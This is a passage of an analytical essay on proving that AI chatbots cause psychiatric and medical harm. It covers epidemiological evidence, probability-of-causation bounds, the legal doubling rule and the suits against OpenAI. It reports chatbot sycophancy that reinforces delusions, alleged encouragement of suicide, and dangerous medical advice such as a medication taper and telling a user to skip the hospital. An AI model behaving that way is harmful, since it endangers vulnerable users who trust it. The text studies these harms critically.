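The timing of the cases is also suggestive. Most of the 86 reports that gave a date placed the onset of harm between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. This could be a natural experiment of the kind Parikh and colleagues describe. But chatbot use was growing anyway, as Morrin and colleagues note, and the support group started collecting reports in August 2025, when events from that spring and summer were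 fresh in people's minds. A better test would compare hospital admissions for psychosis before and after the update, if the hospitals had recorded them in the same way throughout.

News reports are an even more selective source. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviews 71 articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, 35 (57 percent) reported a suicide death. That percentage can't be used as the death rate among harmed users, because the reviewers counted each article separately, even when several covered the same death, and their search terms included "suicide". Deaths also featured in 19 of 21 articles about minors, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. Chatbots might be more dangerous for children, but editors might also be less likely to cover a child's non-fatal crisis than an adult's.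 Only one article drew on police or medical documents.

*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that in a search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, clinicians examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care and found that AI-related psychosis was rare. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 percent of the cases involved a first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may have brought on some of these episodes. But a person in the early stages of psychosis, not yet diagnosed or treated, might also spend long nights talking to a chatbot because of the illness, and the records would look much the same in either case.

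### Why a prevalence is not an effect

A company can count distressed users on a far larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that each week, 0.15 percent of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups may overlap. Gioino puts the first group at about 1.2 million people a week.

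These figures show how often people in danger talk to OpenAI's model, which is a good reason to make its replies safer, but they don't show whether the model puts people in danger. To find that out, we would need to know what share of the same users would have had suicidal plans or intentions that week without ChatGPT. A share of 0.10 percent would mean ChatGPT was raising the rate, and 0.20 percent would mean it was lowering it. The reported share would also rise if users became more willing to confide in the chatbot. Parikh and colleagues compare using platform data alone to studying the harms of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes.

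The figure is uncertain even as a count. OpenAI explains that when a condition is very rare, an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test detects 99 percent of the sick but wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy. Among a million people, the test would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. OpenAI says that small differences in measurement can therefore change its estimates considerably.

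OpenAI also reports that an update reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. This measures the model's behaviour. Injuries might fall by much less if most of the undesirable responses had little effect on users, or by more if a few kinds of response caused most of the injuries.

### Surveys and the people who seek out chatbots

Surveys include people who rarely or never use AI, so they can show whether an injury is more common among people who use it more. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people, of whom 10.3 percent used generative AI daily. Daily users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey can't show whether AI use came before depression, so it would be a mistake to put 1.3 into the formula for the excess fraction as a relative risk and blame AI for 23 percent of the depression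 among daily users. Odds also exaggerate differences in risk when an outcome is common. If 20 percent of other people were depressed, 30 percent higher odds would mean that about 24.5 percent of daily users were depressed, a relative risk of 1.23.

People may also use AI because they are depressed. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) suggests that people with depressive symptoms may turn to ChatGPT when human support is unavailable or when confiding in someone feels risky. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This is evidence that the survey results are not simply an effect of AI, though dependence is only one aspect of use.

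A confounder is a factor that affects both exposure and injury, and it can make a harmless model look dangerous. Suppose the advice model has no effect on injuries. Distressed people have an injury risk of 210 in 100,000 and everyone else has a risk of 10 in 100,000, whether or not they use the model. If 10 percent of non-users are distressed, their overall rate is 30 in 100,000. If 15 percent of users are distressed, their rate is 40 in 100,000. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a relative risk of 1.33, the same as in the running example.

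Comparing distressed users with distressed non-users would reveal the mistake, since both groups have a risk of 210 in 100,000. Researchers would have to measure distress before people start using the model. If they measured it afterwards and the model had caused some of the distress, the comparison would miss part of the harm.

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a pattern that could produce this bias. Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 and used a screening questionnaire to identify 267 at elevated risk of psychosis and 685 at low risk. The two groups were about equally likely to have ever used generative AI, but those at elevated risk had 1.70 to 2.56 times the odds of using it intensively, for example several times a day. They were also more likely to regard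 a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Researchers who found more psychosis among heavy users would therefore have to show that these users had not already been at higher risk. Buck and Maheux surveyed people only once, so they cannot rule out that heavy use contributed to the high scores on the questionnaire.

How much people use AI may also matter less than what they use it for. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found that overall frequency of AI use was unrelated to depressive symptoms after adjustment for other factors. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, while those who used it for companionship had slightly more. But the association with more symptoms was stronger for programming and writing assistance than for companionship. It seems more likely that students who use AI for these tasks differ from others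 in workload or subject than that the tasks themselves are more depressing than AI companionship.

### Trials with a control group

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured, but the trial can only show differences between the groups it compares. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that one well-known randomised trial of chatbots compared ways of interacting, such as text and voice, but had no group that abstained from chatbots. The trial could show whether voice was better or worse than text, but not whether using either was better than not using a chatbot.

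*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of common assistants. Because the control group also gave up assistants briefly, participants were less likely to guess what the researchers expected of them.

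Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported more social support and more in-person contact. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the experiment, at 0.16 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or wider psychological wellbeing.

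This is good evidence that ordinary AI use can make some people slightly lonelier, but the trial has weaknesses. Only 74 percent of the control group completed the final survey of the main experiment, compared with 86 percent of the two-week group. If dropouts differed between the groups, the comparison could be biased, although the estimates were similar when Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for this. All participants had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depended on it most may have stayed away. The trial was designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller effects on mood.

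Stopping AI use also may not exactly reverse the effects of starting it. Participants who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from abstaining, but those who used it for more hours a day did not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years. But they did not randomly assign account age, and early adopters may differ from other users.

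Other trials have found no effect or a benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), university students' loneliness fell over a semester whether or not they had access to a wellbeing app called Flourish, but it fell faster among those who did. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a three-week feasibility trial, compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention. Depressive symptoms fell significantly in both chatbot groups compared with the control group.

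These results don't necessarily conflict, because the trials compared AI use with different alternatives. A student who gets a wellbeing app may gain help she wouldn't otherwise have had. An established ChatGPT user who stops for two weeks may go back to asking a colleague. The second case also involves interference, since the colleague gains a conversation too, and the trial would not measure any benefit they get from it.

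None of these results rules out serious harm to a few users. If a chatbot slightly improved most users' moods but badly affected one in 10,000, a trial of a few hundred people would probably include nobody who was badly affected.

### Persuasion experiments

Researchers can measure the effect of AI on opinions more directly. Nearly everyone has an opinion that could change, so researchers don't need to wait for a rare event. They can ask people for their views before and after a conversation, and it is usually ethical to assign people at random to hear an argument. Parikh and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with a biased model changed the writers' own attitudes, and others in which biased search suggestions changed voting preferences.

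Experimenters could test prolonged exposure in the same way. They could randomly assign some people to a chatbot that covertly argues for a policy over two months, others to a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argues for it, and the rest to a chatbot that never argues for or against it. Comparing each of the first two groups with the third would show how far each kind of persuasion moved opinion.

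Most experiments are much shorter, and Parikh and colleagues compare them to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. We can't estimate the effect of months of use by multiplying the effect of one session, because people might give in to repeated arguments or learn to ignore them. A chatbot that argues only when a topic comes up may also make few arguments, while an openly persuasive one can focus on the issue.

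An experiment with a control group can also show that an effect is small. A collection of cases in which people believed a chatbot had changed their politics could never show this, because it would leave out everyone whose views stayed the same.

A small average effect can still matter when a chatbot has many users. If a chatbot with 10 million users led one in 100 to change sides on an issue, 100,000 people would change sides. But a change of opinion is not yet an injury, so in the earlier vaccine example, researchers would still have to show that slightly less favourable attitudes led to fewer vaccinations and more illness.

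### The Bradford Hill considerations

In 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine considerations for judging whether an association is causal. Epidemiologists still use them, especially when experiments are impossible. One is whether the association has a plausible mechanism. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) contains the best-developed proposal for how chatbots might worsen delusions. Its title refers to a psychiatric phenomenon in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. In the proposed mechanism, a user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more confident and says so, which makes the chatbot more likely to agree again.

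Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, and no human took part. The simulation shows that a language model can contribute to this feedback loop, but it does not measure how often a real person's beliefs would change.

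The table applies all nine considerations to the claim that using chatbots harms mental health.

| Consideration | What it asks | Evidence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Daily users had 30 percent higher odds of depression, which confounding could explain |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | No: surveys and trials point in different directions |
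| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular injury? | No: the Danish cases ranged from delusions to eating disorders |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Usually unclear, and among Chinese adolescents depression predicted later AI dependence |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more injury? | Zhao and colleagues found a larger effect with longer account history, but not with more daily use |
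| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Yes: sycophantic replies could reinforce delusions |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else we know? | Hard to judge, because no nationally representative survey links AI use to health |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Two weeks without AI slightly reduced loneliness, but did not detectably improve mood |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures have similar effects? | Giving up social media increased offline socialising in earlier experiments that Zhao and colleagues cite |

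Hill didn't intend his criteria as a checklist, and a causal claim can be true without meeting most of them. Smoking, for example, does poorly on specificity because it causes many diseases. Only temporality is necessary, because a cause can't come after its effect. Most chatbot studies don't clearly show whether the chatbot use or the injury came first, and this weakens the case for causation more than the variety of reported injuries does.

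For loneliness, the strongest evidence is the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which supports a small effect among regular ChatGPT users. For psychosis and suicide, a plausible mechanism and enough troubling cases exist to justify monitoring, but no controlled study has shown that chatbots raise the rate of either. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the existing reports of psychosis can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it. The lack of controlled evidence does not show that chatbots are safe, because hardly anyone has yet run a study that could detect these effects.

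Any finding of general causation would also need to specify a model and a use. Evidence that a sycophantic version of GPT-4o worsened delusions would not show that its successor does, or that either model is dangerous to someone who uses it for translation. If the added risk were as small as the advice model's 10 in 100,000, a trial the size of Zhao and colleagues' would produce on average only about 0.06 extra injuries, even if all 625 participants used the model for a year. To study such rare injuries, researchers will probably need companies' usage records linked to health records. Parikh and colleagues argue that companies should have to share the data.

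## Whether the AI caused one person's injury

Even if researchers obtained those records and confirmed that the advice model raises the injury rate from 30 to 40 in 100,000, a user who sued over her own injury would still have to show that she would not have been injured without the model. The earlier estimate of a one-in-four chance assumed that the model never prevents an injury. Without that assumption, the same figures fit any chance from one in four to certainty.

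### The probability of causation

The probability of causation (PC) is the probability that an exposed and injured person would not have been injured without the exposure. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, call it the probability of necessity and connect it with the but-for test. They distinguish it from the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that an unexposed and uninjured person would have been injured if exposed. If the advice model never prevents an injury, its probability of necessity is 0.25 and its probability of sufficiency is about 1 in 10,000. The probability of necessity matters to a court after an injury, while the probability of sufficiency matters to someone deciding whether to start using the model.

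*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) uses the example of Ann, who had a headache, took aspirin and recovered. In a large randomised trial on people like her, 30 percent recovered with aspirin and 12 percent without it. Ann needed only these two percentages to make a sensible choice about whether to take aspirin, but they don't settle whether she would have recovered without it.

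Among 100 people like Ann, let x be the number who would recover only if they took aspirin. The totals in this table come from the trial, and the other entries follow from the totals and x.

| | Would not recover without aspirin | Would recover without aspirin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recover with aspirin | x | 30 − x | 30 |
| Would not recover with aspirin | 88 − x | x − 18 | 70 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

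No entry can be negative, so x is between 18 and 30. Ann took aspirin and recovered, so she is one of the 30 people in the top row. The probability that she would not have recovered without the aspirin is x/30, which is between 0.6 and 1. A larger trial would measure the 30 and the 12 more precisely, but it would not determine x.

The same reasoning works for any exposure and outcome. With R₁ as the risk with the exposure, R₀ as the baseline risk and RR as R₁/R₀, the general formula is:

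max{0, 1 − 1/RR} ≤ PC ≤ min{1, (1 − R₀)/R₁}

The lower bound is the excess fraction, or zero if the exposure reduces the overall risk. The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that whether someone had the exposure is unrelated to how she would fare with or without it. It also assumes that the people in the data resemble the claimant in everything relevant that we know about her.

### Bounds for the advice model

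For the advice model, the lower bound is 1 − 30/40, or 0.25, and the upper bound is 1. The true value depends on how many injuries the model prevents. Each row below is consistent with 3,000 injuries without the model and 4,000 with it.

| Injuries the model causes | Injuries it prevents | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.75 |
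| 4,000 | 3,000 | 1.00 |

An injured user's case is stronger if the model protected other people from the same injury. Suppose 3,000 people would have been injured without the model, and it prevented the injury in 2,000 of them. If 4,000 users were injured, only 1,000 of them would have been injured anyway.

The upper bound falls below 1 only if the risks with and without the exposure add up to more than 1, which requires a common outcome. In another of Dawid and colleagues' examples, 32 percent of people have the outcome without the exposure and 78 percent have it with the exposure. Only 68 in 100 people would avoid the outcome without the exposure, so the exposure could have caused it in at most 68 of the 78 who have it with the exposure. The upper bound is therefore 68/78, or about 0.87. For the advice model, 9,997,000 of the 10 million users would have avoided the injury without it, and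 they could include all 4,000 injured users, so the upper bound is 1. Following more users would not lower it, because both numbers would grow in proportion.

The lower bound also depends on the comparator. It is 0.25 when the comparator is no AI, about 0.13 when it is a web search and 0.10 when it is the feasible safer design. A claimant who says that the company should have built the safer design therefore starts with weaker statistical evidence than one who says it should not have released the model.

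Information about different kinds of users can raise the lower bound on PC. In the earlier clinic example, injuries fell from 2,500 to 1,000 among users near a clinic and rose from 500 to 3,000 among users far from one. The relative risk for a claimant who lives far from a clinic is therefore 6, so PC is at least 0.83, while the lower bound for a claimant who lives near one is zero.

Dawid and colleagues show that such data can help even if we don't know which group the claimant belongs to. The model caused at least 2,500 of the 4,000 injuries, all of them far from clinics, so PC for a claimant with an unknown address is at least 0.625. This meets the more-likely-than-not standard, even though the overall relative risk is 1.33. A claimant's lawyer should therefore ask the company for injury rates by region, age and health, as well as the overall rate.

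### When users differ from other people

The no-confounding assumption may hold for Ann, who already knows how bad her headache is, but fail for somebody watching her. Seeing her take aspirin, the observer might infer that her headache is severe and that she is less likely to recover than the average trial participant, with or without the aspirin. Courts are in the observer's position. They may learn that a man asked a chatbot about chest pain every night for a week, which suggests that his heart was already worse than most people's.

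Tian and Pearl showed how to bound PC in this situation by combining an experiment with observational data. The experiment has to measure only how often the injury occurs among people assigned to go without the exposure. The observational data have to cover people who make their own choices, as the claimant did. For a population of N people, let T be the actual number of injuries, B the number that would occur if nobody had the exposure, U the number of injuries among exposed people, and H the number of unexposed people who escape injury. Then, with values below 0 or above 1 cut off as before:

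(T − B)/U ≤ PC ≤ (N − B − H)/U

Consider again a country of 40 million people, 10 million of whom use the advice model and suffer 4,000 injuries. Suppose that we don't know what the users' own baseline risk would have been, but that a trial on a random sample of the whole country finds a risk of 30 in 100,000 without the model. Nationally, 12,000 people would then suffer the injury if nobody used it. What we can conclude depends on the 30 million non-users:

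- If they suffer 9,000 injuries, the users would have suffered 3,000 without the model, and PC is at least 0.25.
- If they suffer 11,000, the users would have suffered only 1,000, and PC is at least 0.75.
- If they suffer 8,000, the users would have suffered 4,000 anyway, and the lower bound is zero.

When non-users suffer 11,000 injuries, the model's users had an unusually low risk of injury without it, but it injured many of them. A simple comparison with non-users would partly hide this harm. The upper bound is 1 in all three cases because nearly all 10 million users would have escaped injury without the model.

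When an outcome is common, the combined data can even settle the question. Suppose that 12 percent of people in Ann's population both decline aspirin and recover. The trial showed that only 12 percent would recover if nobody took it. Everyone who would recover without aspirin is therefore among those who declined it, so Ann, who took it, would not have recovered without it.

Under monotonicity, the assumption that the exposure never prevents the injury, PC can be calculated exactly without the observational data. If there is also no confounding, PC equals its lower bound, which is 0.25 for the advice model. Tian and Pearl proved that this figure is still a lower bound if monotonicity fails.

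Data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If the model lowers the injury rate in some group, as in the clinic example, it must prevent injuries in at least some people. But even if the model raises the rate in every group we examine, each group might still include a few people it protects. For an advice model, a claimant will often find evidence against monotonicity in the company's publicity about users the model helped.

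### The doubling rule

American courts adopted a rule for applying group data to an individual. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of an illness, they infer that it more likely than not caused the claimant's illness. This is because the share of the exposed group's risk that exceeds the baseline is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk, and this share is more than one half when RR is greater than 2.

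Several early cases concerned the 1976 swine flu vaccine, after which some people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a federal court in California reasoned that a relative risk above 2 meant "a greater than 50% chance" that a given case was attributable to the vaccine. A court in Texas reached the same conclusion that year in *Padgett v. United States*. In *Manko v. United States* (1986), a Missouri court added that a relative risk of 2 or less meant the vaccine was not the probable cause.

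*Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer*, a post on defence lawyer Nathan Schachtman's blog Tortini, lists many later rulings. In a 1995 decision in *Daubert*, a suit over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin, a federal appeals court required studies showing that mothers who took the drug were more than twice as likely to have children with limb defects. The Supreme Court of Texas set a similar requirement in *Havner* (1997). But the court in *McDaniel v. CSX* (1997) treated a doubled risk as relevant but not legally required. In 2002, a Kansas court acknowledged that most courts had such a requirement but questioned their reasoning.

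Dawid and colleagues' bounds support the rule when the relative risk is above 2, because PC is then above one half whether or not the exposure also prevents some injuries. This requires an accurate estimate and no confounding. A study that finds a relative risk of 2.1 because heavy users were already ill proves nothing about the claimant. But a relative risk below 2 implies that PC is below one half only if we also assume monotonicity, so *Manko* relied on an assumption that *Cook* did not need. In the clinic example, a court that looked only at the overall relative risk of 1.33 would reject every claimant, although the model had caused at least 2,500 of their 4,000 injuries.

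The epidemiologist Sander Greenland similarly argued in 1999 that it is a mistake to treat the excess fraction as the probability that the exposure caused a person's illness. The excess fraction can miss people who would have fallen ill anyway, but later, such as the soldiers in his earlier example with Robins. Radiation had hastened all 24 leukaemias, but every soldier would lose under the doubling rule because the excess fraction was only 0.25. This is an objection only if courts should treat getting ill earlier as an injury in itself. They have good reason to do so if someone loses five years of healthy life.

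In Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), Schachtman answers that researchers can calculate relative risks within particular periods after the first exposure. This works when an exposure produces a burst of cases. The *Cook* court compared people whose illness began a similar time after exposure, so that a low risk months later would not obscure a high risk in the first weeks.

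However, measuring risk over shorter periods doesn't work for the chatbot that cuts the time to every crisis by a quarter. That chatbot raises the number of crises from 250 to about 333 in every month of the year. The relative risk is 1.33 for each month, just as it is for the whole year, so we couldn't tell from it that the chatbot had hastened every crisis, whichever period we chose.

Schachtman also makes a legal argument in his reply to Greenland on Tortini. He accepts that the objections are "potentially true" but considers them speculative, and he says that the claimant bears the burden of proof. This is persuasive as law, because a claimant who shows only that PC lies between 0.25 and 1 has not shown that it exceeds one half. But the same data don't support a defendant's claim that there was a 75 percent chance the claimant would have been injured anyway. The population evidence leaves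 the matter open, and the court should consider any other evidence about the claimant.

Critics also object to using the rule for general causation. The American Public Health Association complained in a 2004 policy statement that courts required a twofold increase in any study offered to support causation. In Tortini's *The American Public Health Association – Lawsuit Industry Affiliate* (2026), Schachtman agrees that small relative risks can often establish general causation, but says that attributing one person's illness to an exposure often requires a relative risk above 2 "or even larger". Bias in the studies is a reasonable ground for wanting a margin above 2, but a low relative risk still doesn't prove that the exposure was harmless to the claimant.

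The guidance in the manual that American judges consult on such questions has become more cautious. The first edition, in 1994, gave a relative risk above 2.0 as the threshold for concluding that an agent more likely than not caused a disease. The second, in 2000, described specific causation as a legal question and stated that relative risk could be adapted to the civil standard of proof. Schachtman, criticising the epidemiology chapter, noted that by 2015 it included a warning that the calculation based on a doubling of risk is unreliable when an exposure makes a disease occur earlier.

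The fourth edition of the Reference Manual came out on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. In Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), Schachtman finds that the manual's epidemiology chapter keeps much of the previous edition's text and adds a section on genetic studies. When a claimant has a genetic variant linked to the disease, the chapter advises asking whether the variant can cause the disease, whether it acts independently of the exposure, and whether it, rather than the exposure, could explain the claimant's illness.

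The question about independence is the most useful one for chatbot suits. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness might have produced the crisis without any chatbot, which would make it an alternative explanation. Or it might have made him vulnerable to what the chatbot wrote, in which case both were causes.

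Like excess fractions, probabilities of causation for different causes can add up to more than 1, as Dawid and colleagues point out. So even if there is a 90 percent probability that the man's crisis would not have happened without bipolar disorder, the chatbot's probability of causation can still be higher than 10 percent.

### What chat logs add

In a toxic-substance case, the claimant often has to reconstruct an exposure from decades earlier. Toxicologists want to know the dose, which includes both the magnitude and duration of exposure, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). In *Wright v. Willamette* (1996), a federal appeals court required evidence that the claimants had been exposed to levels known to cause their kind of illness, though not a precise table matching exposure to harm. With an AI model, a chat log can show when and for how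 long a user consulted it, what it told her, and sometimes why she followed its advice.

CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over a conversation her daughter had with the chatbot on the night she died. The timing would be significant for someone who rarely used a chatbot, but if someone used one six nights out of seven, a crisis with an unrelated cause would also fall on a night of use about 86 percent of the time. People may also talk to a chatbot more because a crisis has begun. The order of the messages would be better evidence than the date, for example if the daughter mentioned no plan to harm herself until the chatbot had raised the idea.

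A person's dose, meaning their exposure to an AI's output, is easy to count but hard to interpret. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died, told reporters for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Habib had written on the back of a painting that the "flourishing mind" suffers. The repetition is evidence that ideas from the conversations occupied him, although someone would also have to check the log to see who introduced them. Toxicologists can often estimate the harmful dose of a chemical from experiments on animals and cells, but nobody knows how many repetitions of an idea would be harmful, or whether hours of use or particular replies are the right thing to count.

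The content of a log is most useful when the advice was specific and the injury is one that following it would be expected to cause. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on parents who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If so, investigators could compare the schedule with her pharmacy records and remaining pills. A close match would be strong evidence that she followed the advice, and stopping anti-seizure medication can cause seizures. Investigators would still need to consider whether she had already decided to stop and would have done so without a schedule, perhaps more abruptly.

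A user's stated reasons are relevant to that remaining question. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's medical advice caused him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. Delay is a mediator, a step through which the exposure, here the advice, has its effect. Dawid and colleagues show that data on mediators can lower the upper bound on PC. In their example, aspirin works only by changing a bodily state, which occurs in 25 percent of people who take aspirin and 2.5 percent of those who don't. That state raises the chance of recovery from 10 to 90 percent. The overall recovery rates are still 30 and 12 percent, but the range for PC narrows from 0.60–1 to 0.60–0.76.

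Suppose the advice model affects injuries only by making people delay medical care. Of its 10 million users, 300,000 delay care when they have symptoms, and 200,000 would do so without the model. The injury occurs in 1.01 percent of those who delay and 0.01 percent of everyone else. This gives the usual totals of 4,000 injuries with the model and 3,000 without it.

Of the 4,000 injured users, 3,030 delayed care and 970 did not. The model could have caused all 3,030 injuries that followed a delay. It could have caused at most about 20 of the other 970, in people who sought care promptly because of the model and would have avoided injury by waiting. The upper bound on PC is therefore 3,050/4,000, or about 0.76, and the lower bound remains 0.25.

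These figures are for an injured user about whom we know nothing else. If a log shows that the claimant delayed, her PC is the chance that, without the model, she would not have delayed, multiplied by the chance that prompt care would have prevented her injury. We can put the second chance at 99 percent or more, because the injury is so rare among people who don't delay. But the model may account for as few as 100,000 of the 300,000 delays. The lower bound on her PC is therefore 0.33, which is still below one half.

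Now suppose her log shows that she told the model she was about to leave for the hospital, it replied that the pain would probably pass, and she then wrote that she would stay home. If we believe her, she almost certainly would not have delayed without the model, and PC rises to about 0.99. The log is evidence about what she would otherwise have done, so a few sentences in it can raise PC in a way that no amount of population data could.

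This calculation assumes that nothing else influences both the delay and the injury. People with alarming symptoms, for example, may seek help sooner and also be more likely to have a heart attack. The calculation also assumes that the model can't cause the injury in another way, such as by persuading users to stop taking their medicine. Even if it can, data on the mediator can still narrow the range for PC, but not always. In one of Dawid and colleagues' examples, the upper bound is 0.95 with the method that accounts for the mediator and 0.88 when the mediator is ignored.

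Logs also can't show what a user would have done without the chatbot. A user who wrote about leaving for the hospital might have hesitated anyway, or asked a friend who gave the same advice. If the comparison is with a safer design, the log can't show how that design would have replied, and there may be no definite answer because models generate text partly at random. Users may also leave out important facts, such as a divorce, even if they discuss work with a chatbot every day. A reader of the log could then easily blame the chatbot for despair that had other causes.

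Lawyers also choose which logs to bring to court, and everyone who reads them already knows about the injury. Messages that look like obvious warnings afterwards may be common among users who come to no harm. A court would learn more if the company searched for users who had sent similar messages and compared outcomes between those who received the disputed kind of reply and those who received a safer one. This would give the relative risk for people like the claimant, which matters much more to her case than the rate among all users.

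### The suits against OpenAI

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14, 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, four came from private individuals in San Francisco, and one was a family's proposed federal class action over children's data. Florida had already sued in June. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group involved in the four San Francisco suits, had already filed a dozen others with its co-counsel. California's courts have combined many of those earlier suits in one coordinated proceeding, and the group expects the new ones to join it.

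Tech Justice Law (2026) says its complaints accuse OpenAI of negligence that led to Mathias Habib's death and mental health harms to other people. KQED reported on December 1, 2026, that the families were learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Their suits depend on specific causation, so the logs will probably matter more than any relative risk, especially because researchers have not yet established a relative risk for suicide or psychosis.

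The attorneys general, by contrast, mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of harmful products. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the complaints cite suicide, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice as examples of the harm. But a state can generally prove that a company misled the public without proving which users would have escaped injury if the company had told the truth. The state suits could therefore succeed even if no individual claimant could show that ChatGPT more likely than not caused her injury.

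## Losing a chance of a better outcome

If the advice model never prevents an injury, the chance that it caused any one user's injury is one in four, so that user recovers nothing under the more-likely-than-not standard. Judges faced the same difficulty in medical cases long before chatbots existed, usually when a doctor had missed a cancer.

Suppose a patient has a 60 percent chance of dying even with a prompt diagnosis, and the doctor's negligence raises it to 100 percent. When he dies, his family can't show that he would probably have survived with proper care. Neither can the family of any other patient with equally poor odds, so a doctor could neglect all such patients without ever paying damages. The loss-of-chance doctrine lets the family recover 40 percent of the damages for his death, or $400,000 if full damages would be $1 million.

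*Probabilistic Tort Law* (Pressman, 2026) bases this example loosely on *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a Massachusetts case. Lawyers generally trace the doctrine to *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), an English case in which nobody told a beauty contest semi-finalist in time for her to attend the selection of the winners. The court allowed her damages for the lost chance of a prize.

The obstacle can also defeat claims over patients who would probably have recovered with proper care. If negligence raises the risk of death from 30 to 55 percent, a patient who dies would probably have died anyway, because 30 of every 55 deaths would have happened without the negligence. As with toxic substances, statistics alone can prove causation only if the risk has more than doubled.

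### Two ways to describe the loss

Some courts treat the chance of survival as valuable in itself, and its loss as the injury. The family can then meet the ordinary standard of proof, because the doctor very probably did reduce the patient's chance. Other courts treat the death as the injury, but relax the standard of proof and reduce the damages to reflect their doubt about whether the doctor caused the death. Pressman calls the first approach "caused loss of chance" and the second "chance of caused loss".

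The earliest decisions mostly relaxed the standard of proof. Since about the mid-1990s, most states adopting the loss-of-chance doctrine have instead redefined the injury as the lost chance itself, according to an American Law Institute draft that Pressman quotes. Judges find this approach attractive because it leaves the burden of proof formally unchanged.

Law professor Kenneth Simons thinks the redefinition is artificial and has radical implications. In *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome* (2023), he warns that it could make people liable whenever they negligently expose others to harm, even if no harm results. A speeding driver would have injured everyone he endangered, including people he never hit. Likewise, the advice model would have injured all 10 million of its users, because each lost a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping injury. Courts could require claimants to have suffered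 the physical injury too, but Pressman points out that this is hard to justify if they aren't suing over that injury.

Simons would prefer that courts admit they are making an exception to the usual rules of proof, as they already do elsewhere. For example, when nobody knows whether a customer would have followed a proper product warning, many courts presume that she would have.

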